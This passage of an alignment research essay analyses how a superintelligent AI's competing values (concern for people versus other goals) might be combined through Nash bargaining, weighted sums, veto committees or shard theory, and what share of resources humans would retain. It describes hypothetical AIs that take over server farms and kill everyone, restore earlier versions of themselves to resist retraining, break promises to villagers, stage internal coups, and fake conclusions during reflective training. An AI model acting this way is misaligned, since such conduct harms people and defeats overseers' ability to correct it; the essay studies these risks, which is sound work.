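The Nash rule, which maximizes the weighted product of the parties' gains, violates independence. An AI following it is indifferent between giving people everything and giving them nothing, but prefers a coin flip between the two to either. Independence would require the AI to stay indifferent after replacing each option with a coin flip between that option and giving people everything. The first replacement still gives people everything for certain, while the second is the original coin flip, which the AI strictly prefers.

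The Nash rule satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and it follows unanimous preferences whenever every party gains something. The case for abandoning it on reflection therefore depends almost entirely on the independence axiom. *On The Independence Axiom* likens this axiom to Euclid's disputed postulate about parallel lines and describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's use of it. If two people have equal claims to something indivisible, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them outright, even though one person ends up with it either way.

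### What people would lose

Suppose the AI replaces its bargain with a weighted sum designed to reproduce the same division. Each side's weight must then be the rate at which a small rise in its score raises the logarithm of the Nash product at that division. This rate is the side's exponent divided by its gain. In the running example, the weights are 0.1/0.1 = 1 for people and 0.9/0.9 = 1 for everything else. The human term therefore needs as much weight as all the other values together, even though it has only a tenth of the bargaining influence. Unequal weights would send the whole stock to one side.

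With equal weights, however, the total is x + (1 − x) = 1 for every division. Under its new utility function, the AI is indifferent between giving people everything, nothing or the tenth that its values agreed on.

Any small advantage then decides the matter. If the AI finds a way to make the other use of resources 1 percent more productive, the total becomes

x + 1.01(1 − x) = 1.01 − 0.01x,

which is highest when people get nothing. If the values had still been bargaining, the improvement would have multiplied the Nash product by the same constant for every division, and people would have kept their tenth. A 1 percent improvement in the human use would have given people everything.

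This extreme sensitivity comes from the straight frontier. If the human score is the square root of people's share, the bargain gives people 5.3 percent, and a suitable weighted sum is highest only at that same division. The 1 percent improvement then lowers their share only to 5.2 percent. If people need only a billionth of the stock, they still get it after the conversion, so the human goals that would lose most are those that can use unlimited resources.

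*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) discusses the same difficulty for a machine that serves two parties. On a flat stretch of the frontier, choosing the weights guarantees only that the machine lands somewhere on that stretch. Critch suggests altering the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. In the AI's case, how strongly the frontier curved would determine how much competing uses of resources could improve before people lost their share.

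### Bargaining over policies

Bargainers representing each value would want more than an agreement on weights if they foresaw this problem. They could bargain over a policy, which is a plan for what the AI will do in every situation it might face, or sign a binding contract. Alignment researchers use "values handshake" for an agreement that merges several values or agents into one policy or utility function.

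A contract could guarantee people a tenth of the resources whatever the AI later discovered. But if both sides have linear values, neither would choose it. Suppose the other use of the resources could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 times as productive as the human one, with every figure in between equally likely. Nash bargaining over policies, with exponents of 0.1 and 0.9, then leads to a deal in which people get everything if the other use turns out to be less than about 0.92 times as productive, and nothing otherwise.

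| | Human score (expected) | Other values' score (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed tenth | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Conditional deal | 0.109 | 0.901 |

Both sides do better in expectation under the conditional deal, and a weighted sum with weights of about 0.92 and 1 would carry it out exactly. So a linear human term would lose nothing by its own standards if the AI converted the bargain into that sum. But people would have an 89 percent chance of getting nothing, for the same reason that linear delegates in a parliament prefer a lottery when using everything for one purpose is more productive.

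Critch proved that if an AI can make a random choice at the start and then stick to it, every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for everyone. Nash bargaining selects an efficient policy, so when the AI chooses one complete policy for all time, a bargain and a suitable weighted sum can recommend the same policy. They differ when several policies tie for the highest weighted sum, because the weights then don't identify the agreed policy, and when the AI reconsiders its plan after learning something new.

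### Who would enforce the agreement

The conditional deal becomes hard to keep once the facts are known. If the other use proves more productive, the human term has nothing further to gain from the agreement. If it proves less productive, values with nine tenths of the influence must give up the whole stock. No outside authority enforces a contract between two values in one mind the way a court can enforce one between two companies.

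The AI might avoid the problem by rewriting itself. As soon as it knew which value had won, it could become a maximizer of that value alone, leaving no losing value to resist. This gives values that cannot trust each other a reason to merge. But it works only if neither side controls the part of the system that does the rewriting. If the dominant values controlled it, they could honor the deal when they won and ignore it when they lost.

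In *Coalitional agency* (2024), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asks what would make such agreements binding. He treats an agent's goals as subagents that try to preserve themselves and bargain over how the agent develops. A goal that gained influence early might keep it after the others had become far more sophisticated, much as childhood goals still affect adults. But later versions of the agent would be under heavy pressure to break commitments made by earlier, less informed versions.

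Ngo's tentative answer appeals to symmetry. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. All versions of the agent benefit if they can trust one another, so many agents might settle on keeping their word. He adds that an agent with growing resources can usually satisfy its past selves with a small share of those resources. He acknowledges that the whole account is speculative.

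The symmetry argument works best for an agent that still needs its own future cooperation. A superintelligence that had secured everything within reach and was dividing it for the last time might gain little more from a reputation with itself. It would also be more tempted to break a promise of a tenth of the universe than a promise to leave Earth alone.

Ngo has since proposed that subagents would bargain over procedures for making decisions, because they cannot foresee every situation. They would look for procedures that give each party the best result when it follows them honestly. For example, "I cut, you choose" lets two people divide a cake without trusting each other. In the running example, the subagents for the other values could divide the stock into ten parts that they considered equally good, and the subagent for the human term could choose one. People would get at least a tenth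 of the stock's value by their own standards, and probably the part containing Earth.

Alternatively, the human term could alone determine certain decisions, such as those about Earth. A party that retains some control can respond if another party cheats. When agents merge into a weighted sum, each has a reason to exaggerate what it has at stake. This is a serious concern for separate AIs with private information, but two values in one network may draw on the same information, which would prevent such exaggeration. The harder problem inside one mind is probably keeping the dominant values from changing the procedure.

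### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, rejects the premise that a rational agent must obey independence. He calls his alternative geometric rationality, and *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* presents a simplified version. In the form relevant here, the agent evaluates a prospect by taking the weighted geometric mean of each value's expected score, which is the weighted Nash product with a fallback of zero. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer is the special case with only one value.

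Garrabrant's main example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob learns that he has an 80 percent chance of a job offer in California. He would love to live there, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They plan to move to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already does so well in the more likely case.

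Some illustrative scores show how the product rule leads to this plan.

| | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 80 percent California, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 1.4 | 11.5 |
| 80 percent California, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 1 | 8.8 |

California scores 10 for Bob and 1 for Alice. The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but prefers Atlanta when both plans include the same chance of California, which violates independence.

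The usual objection is that someone could exploit the couple. Suppose the job offer falls through. If they then compared the two cities afresh, they would pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, and would have been better off choosing Boston from the start. Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse to switch, because they are following a policy they chose before they knew about the job. Such an agent is "updateless", meaning it still gives weight to possibilities it now knows did not occur.

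*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends the independence axiom by examining sequences of choices. It also describes the standard objection that many seemingly reasonable people violate the axiom. In the best-known case, from the economist Maurice Allais, people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Independence rules out that combination. Such examples show that the axiom is less obvious than it looks, but they do not establish that a superintelligence would reject it.

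Critics of the couple example say Bob could insure Alice instead. If the offer fell through, they would move to Boston and Bob would more than compensate her for the move. Garrabrant assumes that no adequate compensation is possible. An AI dividing galaxies could often transfer resources between its values, so it would have less need for his kind of fairness, but it could not compensate people who had died.

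Fairness across possible worlds could also hurt people. If the human term had a good chance of an excellent outcome and was unlucky, a geometrically rational AI might give people less afterwards than if they had never had that chance, because it would count the lost opportunity as part of their share. Garrabrant's theory allows a sophisticated agent to keep a bargain, but its terms could be very bad for the people who actually exist.

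### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem can fail when the parties disagree about facts. Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who share a robot that will divide a cake. Each scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at zero. Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 percent sure that the tint will be green, even though each knows what the other believes.

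Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Both would rather bet, with Alice getting the whole cake if it looks red and Bob getting it if it looks green, because each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Critch proved that no robot maximizing a weighted sum with fixed weights can carry out this policy, and that anything such a robot does is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

An efficient policy must instead judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and change the weights as evidence comes in. After each observation, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the machine observed. Suppose the human side starts with a weight of 0.1 and the other side with 0.9. If the human side gave the observation a probability of 90 percent and the other side gave it 10 percent, both weights become 0.09 before rescaling, so the parties now count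 equally. If the opposite had happened, the weights would have become 0.01 and 0.81, leaving the human side with 1/82 of the total.

If the parties share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Harsanyi's fixed weights are this special case of Critch's result. The case probably applies to an AI with a single model of the world that all its values use. The weights would shift only if different parts of the system made different predictions and kept disagreeing after seeing the same evidence.

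Bets of this kind also cast doubt on ex-ante Pareto. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) credits the economist Philippe Mongin with showing in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ, and with naming the cause "spurious unanimity" two years later. Unanimity is spurious when the parties agree on an option only because their differences in values and beliefs cancel out. Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) argues that a shared preference should not bind a group whose members hold it for conflicting reasons. Alice and Bob both want the bet, but at least one of them has badly misjudged the camera. An AI whose values all favored staking Earth on a factual dispute would have good reason to investigate the facts first.

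### Committees with vetoes

An agent can also depart from expected utility by having incomplete preferences. In *Why Subagents?*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2019) imagines an agent that keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered mushroom and keeps a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni. The agent is not indifferent between them, since it might keep the pepperoni even when offered a slightly better mushroom pizza. Wentworth shows that a committee of utility maximizers in which every member has a veto can represent any such preferences, provided they contain no cycles. Nobody can drain this committee's money through a cycle of trades. He thought that markets worked this way and that human minds probably did too.

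A veto could protect people however small the human term's weight was. If humans controlled Earth, the human term could block any plan to dismantle it. But the other values could also block any plan to give people something new.

Wentworth later changed his mind after the alignment researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that such a committee wastes opportunities. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares's account of their debate, argues that a capable system would not keep passing up free gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain the argument using the example of two people who must share a pizza.

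| | John's score | David's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they can remain stuck with mushroom even when the two trades together would have gotten them pepperoni.

They can do better with a contract under which each sometimes gives up a veto. Suppose the contract makes them switch from mushroom to anchovy 10 percentage points more often, and from anchovy to pepperoni 10 points more often. They end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni 10 points more often and mushroom 10 points less often. Each gains 0.1 in expectation. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee would keep signing such contracts until its preferences had no important gaps, and would then act as a single utility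 maximizer.

Converting the bargain into a weighted sum need not leave the minor value with nothing. If that value is concern for people and it carries a veto, any agreement must serve it better in expectation than no agreement, so the resulting agent would have to take people's interests into account. The strength of the veto would affect the weight those interests receive. But the contracts are randomized, and if concern for people is linear in resources, the agreement might risk people's safety for a chance at far more resources.

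Wentworth and Lorell also list weaknesses in the argument. The parties might disagree about which trades will come up, or bargaining might break down. Their committee members are oddly inconsistent, since they consider only the next trade when they veto but think far ahead when they sign contracts. This inconsistency could arise if something outside the committee, such as a designer or the training process, shaped the preferences in advance.

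The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make AIs accept being shut down, argues this last point. An agent that looked ahead would accept anchovy if it knew pepperoni would follow, so it could avoid the waste without completing its preferences. An agent that did not look ahead would never notice what it had missed, so it would have no reason to change. One reply is that Thornley's agent may fill the gaps in its preferences anyway, because each choice restricts its later ones. His objection still weakens the claim that intelligence alone would turn a committee into a utility maximizer.

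Irreversible losses also limit these contracts. John can accept anchovy because a later trade may bring pepperoni. But if the human term's veto over dismantling Earth were traded away and people died as a result, no later trade could bring them back. If the human term placed value on those particular people, the contract would have to provide compensation before Earth was dismantled or guarantee that they would survive elsewhere.

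### Whether the axioms bind a superintelligence

Arguments for the axioms often warn that an agent that breaks them will lose money to someone who spots the inconsistency. A superintelligence that controlled everything within reach would have no such trading partners. It could still waste resources by its own standards, but it would avoid this kind of waste if it chose an efficient policy and kept to it, even if it used the Nash rule to choose. The pressure to switch to a weighted sum comes mainly from reopening the decision later, when a change of policy may better serve the AI's dominant values.

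The axioms also assume that the AI can assign probabilities to outcomes. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* objects that Harsanyi's approach requires a great deal of information, perhaps more than anyone can obtain, since decision makers often have no idea what the probabilities are. A superintelligence would know far more than people do, but it might be just as uncertain as they are about alien civilizations or the distant future.

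An AI could also obey all the axioms and still keep its bargain, if it valued keeping it. Suppose it adds a penalty of (x − 0.1)² to its equal-weight sum, so that its total falls as people's share moves away from the agreed tenth. After the 1 percent improvement, it maximizes

x + 1.01(1 − x) − (x − 0.1)².

The best share is now 9.5 percent instead of zero. This AI is a consistent utility maximizer, but it has a third value besides the two in the bargain, so Harsanyi's theorem does not reduce its choices to a weighted sum of the original two. But with a penalty of this size, people would again get nothing if the other use became 20 percent more productive.

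## What shard theory says about how learned values combine

Nash bargaining and Harsanyi's theorem both start from values that can score every possible outcome, but training may not produce such values. Shard theory, which Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and other alignment researchers set out in 2022, instead treats values as a collection of shards, each active only in certain situations. In an interview with Pope, Filan (2023) asked whether a superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimize one coherent goal or have a mishmash of desires that depended on the context. An AI with context-dependent desires might bargain with itself, or it might just follow whichever desire was strongest at the time.

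### How reward creates shards

In reinforcement learning, a training program rewards a system for some actions and adjusts its network to make those actions more likely in similar situations. Shard theory holds that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that the system need not come to want the reward itself.

The theory's standard example is a baby with a pouch of juice. The baby grabs the juice in front of it and drinks, and the sweet taste strengthens that reflex. Later, when the juice is behind it, the baby happens to turn around, sees the pouch and drinks again. This time the reward also strengthens the habit of turning around when the baby knows there is juice behind it. After many such episodes, the baby has a large collection of habits tied to its picture of the world, which together form a juice shard.

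As the baby learns to plan, its shards influence the plans by "bidding" for them. The juice shard pushes the baby's thinking in directions that have led to juice before, perhaps by bringing a memory of juice to mind. It does not normally search for the best way to get juice. If the baby has never tried a trick, the juice shard is no more likely to produce it than any other random behavior.

A shard can be crude and still count as a value. Turner describes someone whose candy shard has thousands of parts. One makes the person reach for candy in plain view, another makes them plan to get some when they are hungry, and a third makes them salivate when they hear the word. Without the third part, the person would still value candy. The situation matters much more than any one part. In Turner's account of the famous obedience experiments, a stern man in a lab coat activates habits of deference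 that a small dog does not.

### Bids as a weighted sum with changing weights

Shard theory has no agreed formula for combining bids, but the simplest possibility is that they add up. Let g₁(c) be how active the first shard is in context c, and let b₁(a) be how strongly it bids for action a. The total for that action is then

g₁(c)b₁(a) + g₂(c)b₂(a) + …

and the AI usually picks the action with the highest total. This is a weighted sum whose weights change with the context. Turner's description points in this direction, since he treats a shard's strength as its control over the "logits" of the next thought, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

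Suppose an AI finds a valuable ore deposit under a village and considers two plans.

| | Bid from concern for people | Bid from the value for computers |
|---|---|---|
| Mine elsewhere | 1 | 0.4 |
| Mine under the village | 0 | 1 |

While the AI is talking to the villagers, its concern for people has an activation of 0.8 and its desire for computers has an activation of 0.2. Mining elsewhere scores 0.88 and mining under the village scores 0.20, so the AI prefers to mine elsewhere. While it is scheduling its excavators, the activations are 0.05 and 0.95, and it prefers to mine under the village, by 0.95 to 0.43. The AI might sincerely promise to spare the village and destroy it a week later. An AI that always gave concern for people the average of its two activations, 0.425, would spare the village in both situations.

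A bid's size is its effect on the AI's decisions, so bids have natural units. But we can't infer from this how a bid grows with the resources at stake. If concern for people produces the same bid for one habitat as for a thousand, it behaves like a value that needs only limited resources. Whether the bid stays the same depends on what the AI learned from its rewards.

### The diamond story

In 2022, Turner told a detailed story about how simple training could produce an AI that made enormous numbers of diamonds. He chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, so it did not matter for his purposes that the AI killed everyone. He described the story as a template with many invented details, and it was not his best guess about how advanced AI would arrive.

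The AI first learns about the world from large datasets, including examples of people moving towards diamonds. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs and other objects. This strengthens a simple tendency to approach a diamond when there is one. The tasks become harder, such as mazes and games of chess, but each still ends with a diamond. Since the diamond shard contributes to every reward, it grows faster than the others. The AI also develops shards for playing games and gaining power, and a weak one for human approval.

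The trainers also offer the AI gambles. It can have two diamonds for certain or a 50 percent chance of five, and they reward it for gambling. If its value for n diamonds grows as n^(1−k), where k measures how fast returns diminish, it prefers the gamble only when

½ × 5^(1−k) > 2^(1−k),

which requires k to be below about 0.24. The training therefore favors a value that is almost linear in diamonds. The approval shard receives no such training and may have much faster diminishing returns. Under a weighted sum, its share would then shrink as the AI's resources grew. Trainers could affect the human share in this way without ever rewarding the AI for anything to do with people.

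Eventually the AI can predict its own behavior, including which situations will activate which shards. Turner compares this to someone who wants pretzels only when they are near a bag of them. If they didn't know this about themselves, they would wrongly expect to walk past the bag. The AI also realizes that further training could weaken its interest in diamonds, so it takes precautions, such as restoring an earlier version of itself if its values drift. While it takes over the world's server farms and kills everyone, it also has to guard against an "internal coup", in which one shard suddenly rewrites the AI in its own favor.

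Part of the diamond shard is a liking for looking at diamonds, which sometimes makes the AI go to see the ones nearby and miss a brief chance to collect 100 others far away. It could collect the distant ones first and still look at the nearby ones afterwards. All of the AI's active shards would do at least as well under a policy that avoided such mistakes, so in the next step, the values handshake, they settle on a single utility function that applies in every situation.

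Before the handshake, the shards in Turner's AI bid for each action, much as in a weighted sum with changing weights. During the handshake they could bargain, although Turner does not specify a bargaining rule. Many utility functions would avoid wasting the 100 diamonds, and they could weight the shards very differently. Turner expects the diamond-collecting parts to dominate because training strengthened them most.

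Turner says the handshake takes place among the shards that are active at that moment. The approval shard is active mainly near humans, in situations like those of early training. By the time of the handshake, the AI has killed all the humans, so even a very generous bargaining rule would come too late to help them.

### A share set by how often concern for people is active

An AI's values might never reach a handshake, or might reach one only after the AI has committed most of its resources. People's share would then depend on how often concern for them won the bidding. Suppose the AI allocates its stock through many separate decisions. If concern for people wins a fraction f of them, weighting each decision by the resources at stake, people's share is x = f. This share is proportional in a sense, but the proportion depends on which situations the AI meets and which values those situations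 activate.

Training could give a very misleading impression of f. An AI assistant's concern for people might be active in nine tenths of its conversations. If the AI later controlled 20 billion galaxies, nearly all its decisions would be about places where no person had ever been. Suppose concern for people determined every decision about our solar system and no others. People would have one star out of roughly 10²², far less than a billionth of the resources. But they would keep Earth and the Sun, so they would be better off than with a one-in-ten chance of owning everything.

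This works only if the AI thinks of Earth's inhabitants when it makes decisions about Earth. Nate Soares points out that most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet a person can drop a nuclear bomb. An AI expanding its industry might decide on each new power plant separately. No single decision would seem to be about human lives, but the plants' combined heat could boil the oceans.

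A capable planner would probably foresee those deaths, which might be enough to protect people. In Turner's account, shards can bid on a plan's predicted consequences as well as on what the AI sees in front of it. So the result would depend on what training had connected to the AI's concern. A forecast of boiling oceans would activate a concern connected to the thought of someone dying, but it might have no effect on one connected to a user's distressed message.

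The AI's other values could also keep its concern for people inactive. Turner imagines a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he abuses his wife. If he knows this about himself, he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the tendency. An AI driven mainly by a value for computers might treat its concern for people the same way. It could hand all decisions about Earth to a subsystem that handled only masses and temperatures, so that the concern had almost no influence even if it remained as strong as ever.

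### Whether shards can negotiate

Parties to a bargain must be able to tell which agreements they prefer and hold out for a better one. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Shard Theory* suggests that shards in a large network could be intelligent enough to play negotiation games with one another, and that this might explain why people act against their own better judgment. But the theory's original account estimated that most shards optimize only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does.

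A shard may not have the kind of preferences that bargaining theory needs. Turner says that a candy shard need not rank all its possible outputs or score them numerically. He calls the idea of maximizing such a value "a type error", since it treats the value as a quantity. The Nash rule multiplies the parties' gains, so applying it would first require a measure of what each shard gains from an agreement.

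Critics have complained that shard theory doesn't explain how simple learned reactions become agents that can negotiate. One commenter on the diamond story noted that its shards start as simple rules, such as approaching a diamond, and end up as something like rational agents with beliefs and desires. AI researchers already had trouble explaining how a set of simple heuristics could become a rational agent, and the commenter thought shard theory had moved that problem inside the mind. Another critic thought the theory's supporters were so determined to reject the idea of a utility maximizer that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

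Another skeptic doubted that sophisticated game theory takes place among the shards in a brain, or that coalitions of shards would preserve an AI's values. A single goal-directed shard might take over instead, or many shards might merge into one. If that happened during training, long before the AI could redesign itself, concern for people might never be part of a bargain.

Turner replied that the gap was smaller than the first commenter suggested but "still substantial". He partly answered the objection by arguing that learning discourages indecision. A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult would reach neither, so it learns to make plans that serve several shards at once. This explains why shards coordinate, but not why they would bargain, since a planner that added up the bids and stuck with the winner would also stop dithering. Turner was unsure in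 what respects shards are like agents.

Turner later commented that he had burned out before getting past the basics of the theory. He had also come to think theoretical progress was less important, especially since he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He turned to experiments and said he later found evidence of this in a network trained to solve mazes. He had begun to describe how a planner made of shards might work, but his published sketch evaluates plans with a single diamond shard, so it has no rule for dividing anything between two shards.

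An AI as a whole might be able to bargain on behalf of even very simple shards. A reader who defended the theory argued that intelligence comes from shards acting together, since planning and evaluation are themselves made of shards. A reflective AI could list its values, work out what each would gain from various policies and choose a compromise. A shard of concern for people could be simple and still benefit, just as a child can benefit from a good lawyer without understanding the law. But the AI would also be bargaining for all its other values, and the strongest ones would have the most influence over how it bargained.

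### Which shards survive reflection

Soares doubts that anyone can tell from an AI's shards what it will value after reflection. Someone who could drop a bomb but not kill face to face has inconsistent values, and could resolve this by deciding to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones. An AI that reasoned the first way might extend its concern for people to other galaxies, while one that reasoned the second way might lose the only thing protecting Earth.

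He also argues that a value's strength before reflection doesn't reliably predict its strength afterwards. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, but after some thought the unease might outweigh the enjoyment. Soares uses this example to explain why even a strong diamond shard might not survive, but it also suggests that a weak concern for people could become stronger. It still counts against any prediction that people would get a tenth of the resources because concern for them had a tenth of the influence during training.

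Turner answered that an AI that chose plans mainly for the diamonds they produced would not adopt a utility function it expected to produce fewer. This gives a dominant value some protection, but a minor value may be unable to block such a change. He also thought a shard's strength mattered somewhat, since people are more likely to endorse something they often enjoy than something they don't. But to last, a shard seemingly has to be active in many situations, including during reflection.

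Turner then distinguished between two kinds of conflict. Enjoyment of mocking others directly opposes kindness and empathy, so those values give the agent a reason to remove it. An interest in making diamonds and an interest in making staples compete only for materials and energy. There, Turner expected the shards to trade and specialize, with perhaps one kind of comet going to diamonds and another to staples. He acknowledged that the outcome might differ, and called for a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

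To see what trade could do for people, suppose there are equal amounts of two kinds of comet. Icy comets provide two thirds of the possible score for people and one third of the possible score for computers, and rocky comets provide the reverse. Concern for people has a weight of one tenth, and neither side gets anything without an agreement.

| | Human score | Computer score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: all comets go to computers | 0 | 1 |
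| A tenth of each kind goes to people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nash bargain: 30 percent of the icy comets go to people | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The bargain doubles the human score relative to the proportional split without lowering the computers' score. A weighted sum would also divide comets by suitability, but only if people could use icy comets more than nine times as well as computers could. Specialization could therefore occur without bargaining, so if we saw it in an AI, we could not tell from that which rule the AI was following.

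Concern for people could involve either kind of conflict. If it favors building habitats, it resembles the interest in staples. If it opposes killing, it conflicts directly with any plan for fast expansion that would destroy Earth, so the AI's other values would favor removing it. People alive now would benefit most from the second form. The other values might favor removing it only weakly, because sparing people would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and tampering with its own values would carry some risk.

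Another commenter expects the final utility function to be shaped by only one or very few shards, those most closely tied to the AI's reflective thinking. An urge to do science or seek power might be one of them, since it would connect to the planning system that first does the reflecting. The rest would be like the urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which a person plans around but does not consider a fundamental moral good. Soares similarly expects many shards to concern thinking itself, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. If concern for people were only an urge triggered by conversation, it could be very strong during conversations and still have no weight in the final utility function.

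Trainers might be able to change this. A different commenter suggested treating reflection as a context like any other. Trainers could have the AI reflect on its own values and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. The same method could strengthen concern for people during reflection, where it would matter most. But an AI that understood the exercise might write the conclusion its trainers reward without actually reaching it.

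Many similar shards could also outvote a minor one. A commenter imagined shards that vote with weights, and expected training to increase a shard's weight exponentially with the number of bits of information it predicts correctly. If each bit doubled the weight, a lead of thirty bits would make one shard about a billion times as influential as another. A group of closely related shards could then hold most of the weight and control everything the AI did. Turner objected that human values clearly do not behave like this, and that training by reward is not the same as prediction. But similar shards could outvote others even without exponential growth. As with overlapping values in a weighted sum, separate shards for computers, energy and power could together outvote a concern for people that was stronger than any one of them.

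Turner expects many minds made of shards to become expected-utility maximizers eventually. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but ends up with less of both because daydreams about dogs distract it from its work. The agent would want to fix this, but it would reject any utility function that it expected to lead to something absurd, such as a universe half filled with tiny objects that barely counted as dogs. The researcher Wei Dai replied that shards might not be clever enough to avoid choosing badly, and that competition might force AIs to become optimizers before they were ready. Even a utility function that suited all the AI's shards might be terrible for people.

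### If the shards do not agree

A shard can't leave the network, and the network keeps acting while its shards disagree. If the shards failed to reach a bargain, they would therefore most likely keep bidding as before. People would then get a share of resources only from decisions where concern for them was already winning.

Let f again be the fraction of resources that concern for people wins through bidding, and let e be the fraction that the AI wastes by working against itself. If both sides' values are linear, the fallback formula becomes

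x = f + we.

| Won by bidding (f) | Weight in the bargain (w) | Wasted without agreement (e) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.1 | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| One millionth | 0.1 | One millionth | 1.1 millionths |
| One millionth | One millionth | 1 percent | 1.01 millionths |
| Nothing | One millionth | 1 percent | One hundred-millionth |

Even with a weight of one tenth, people get at most about 0.1 percent of the resources. But the smallest share in the table is still ten times the one-billionth that preserving Earth might take.

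The waste that could be avoided only through agreement with the AI's concern for people may be much smaller than the total. If the AI wavered between two computer designs, its other values could settle the matter among themselves. Concern for people would have leverage only over waste it helped to cause, for instance by making the AI halt a mine in one situation and restart it in another. If this concern was rarely active, it would seldom disrupt anything, so the other values would have little reason to make concessions to it.

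Another possible fallback, a veto for every shard, could protect people. The commenter who raised it, however, thought it required very intelligent shards and many specific assumptions, and Turner did not expect it to happen. His sketch of a planner starts from a plan to do nothing, which would leave Earth alone if each change needed approval from a shard that cares about people. But the planner looks at five modifications at a time and accepts the first one that leads to more diamonds. An internal coup would be even worse, because the dominant shards could delete the AI's concern for people.

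An early handshake would probably be best for people. While the AI still spent most of its time working with them, its concern for them would often be active and could take part in the agreement. The concern's fallback would be weaker than the many decisions it was winning at that stage might suggest. An AI that predicts its own behavior, as Turner's does, would foresee that the concern would rarely be active once the AI's industry had spread beyond Earth. Shards bargaining over the whole future would use that much smaller figure for f.

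## What experiments with trained systems show

Experiments could help show whether an AI settles conflicts between its values by weighted sum, bargaining or turn-taking, because each would produce a different response to changes in payoffs. Nobody appears to have observed bargaining over resources between values inside a network. But researchers have asked language models to rank outcomes, take gambles, split budgets and keep several needs in balance, and each of these tests addresses part of the question.

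### What would tell the models apart

In the running example, a unit of resources does as much for people as for the AI's other values. An experimenter could change this by making each unit p times as productive for people. If people's weight is a tenth, they get nothing under a linear weighted sum when p is below 9 and everything when p is above 9. If both values have moderately diminishing returns (k = 1/2), people's share x rises smoothly with p, following x/(1 − x) = p/81. Under Nash bargaining with a fallback of zero, people's share does not depend on p, because p multiplies the product by the same number for every division.

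| Productivity for people (p) | Human share, linear sum | Human share, sum with k = 1/2 | Human share, sum of logarithms or Nash bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 percent | 10 percent |
| 8 | 0 | 9 percent | 10 percent |
| 10 | 100 percent | 11 percent | 10 percent |
| 81 | 100 percent | 50 percent | 10 percent |

The bargain shifts gradually as p rises if one side has a guaranteed fallback. If people were sure to score 0.05 without an agreement, their share would fall from 14.5 percent at p = 1 to 10.5 percent at p = 10.

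A system made of shards could change its division even if p stayed the same. For example, an AI might spare a village while talking to the villagers but dig it up while scheduling excavators, even though the payoffs are identical. A good experiment would therefore vary the payoffs first and then the setting, holding the other fixed each time.

Two things could mislead the experimenter. An AI that maximizes a linear sum but sometimes picks the worse option would show a gradual change on average, even though each decision was all or nothing. An AI's behavior may also change because its expectations about what will happen have changed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from repeated games, points out that an action can have different values under different assumptions about planning or about a partner, even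 if preferences stay fixed.

If neither side gets anything without an agreement, Nash bargaining and a sum of logarithms choose the same division at every p, so researchers cannot tell them apart from divisions alone. Gambles can help, because an AI that maximized a sum of logarithms would refuse any risk of leaving one side with nothing, while a Nash bargainer might accept it. Researchers could also change what each side would get without an agreement while keeping the possible divisions the same. This would change the division chosen by bargaining but not the one chosen by the sum of logarithms. Even if the AI's choices matched Nash bargaining, a single planner could have calculated the Nash product without containing any parties that bargain. To check for such parties, researchers would have to look inside the network for parts that hold out for better terms.

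### One utility function and its shape

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models a questionnaire that included lotteries, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. They compared the utility they had fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The expected-utility axioms require the two to be equal, and the gap between them shrank as the models grew. This is some evidence for a weighted sum rather than a bargain, because the Nash rule can rank a coin flip above both of its outcomes. But the rule does so only when the outcomes favor different values, and the lotteries were not designed to have such outcomes.

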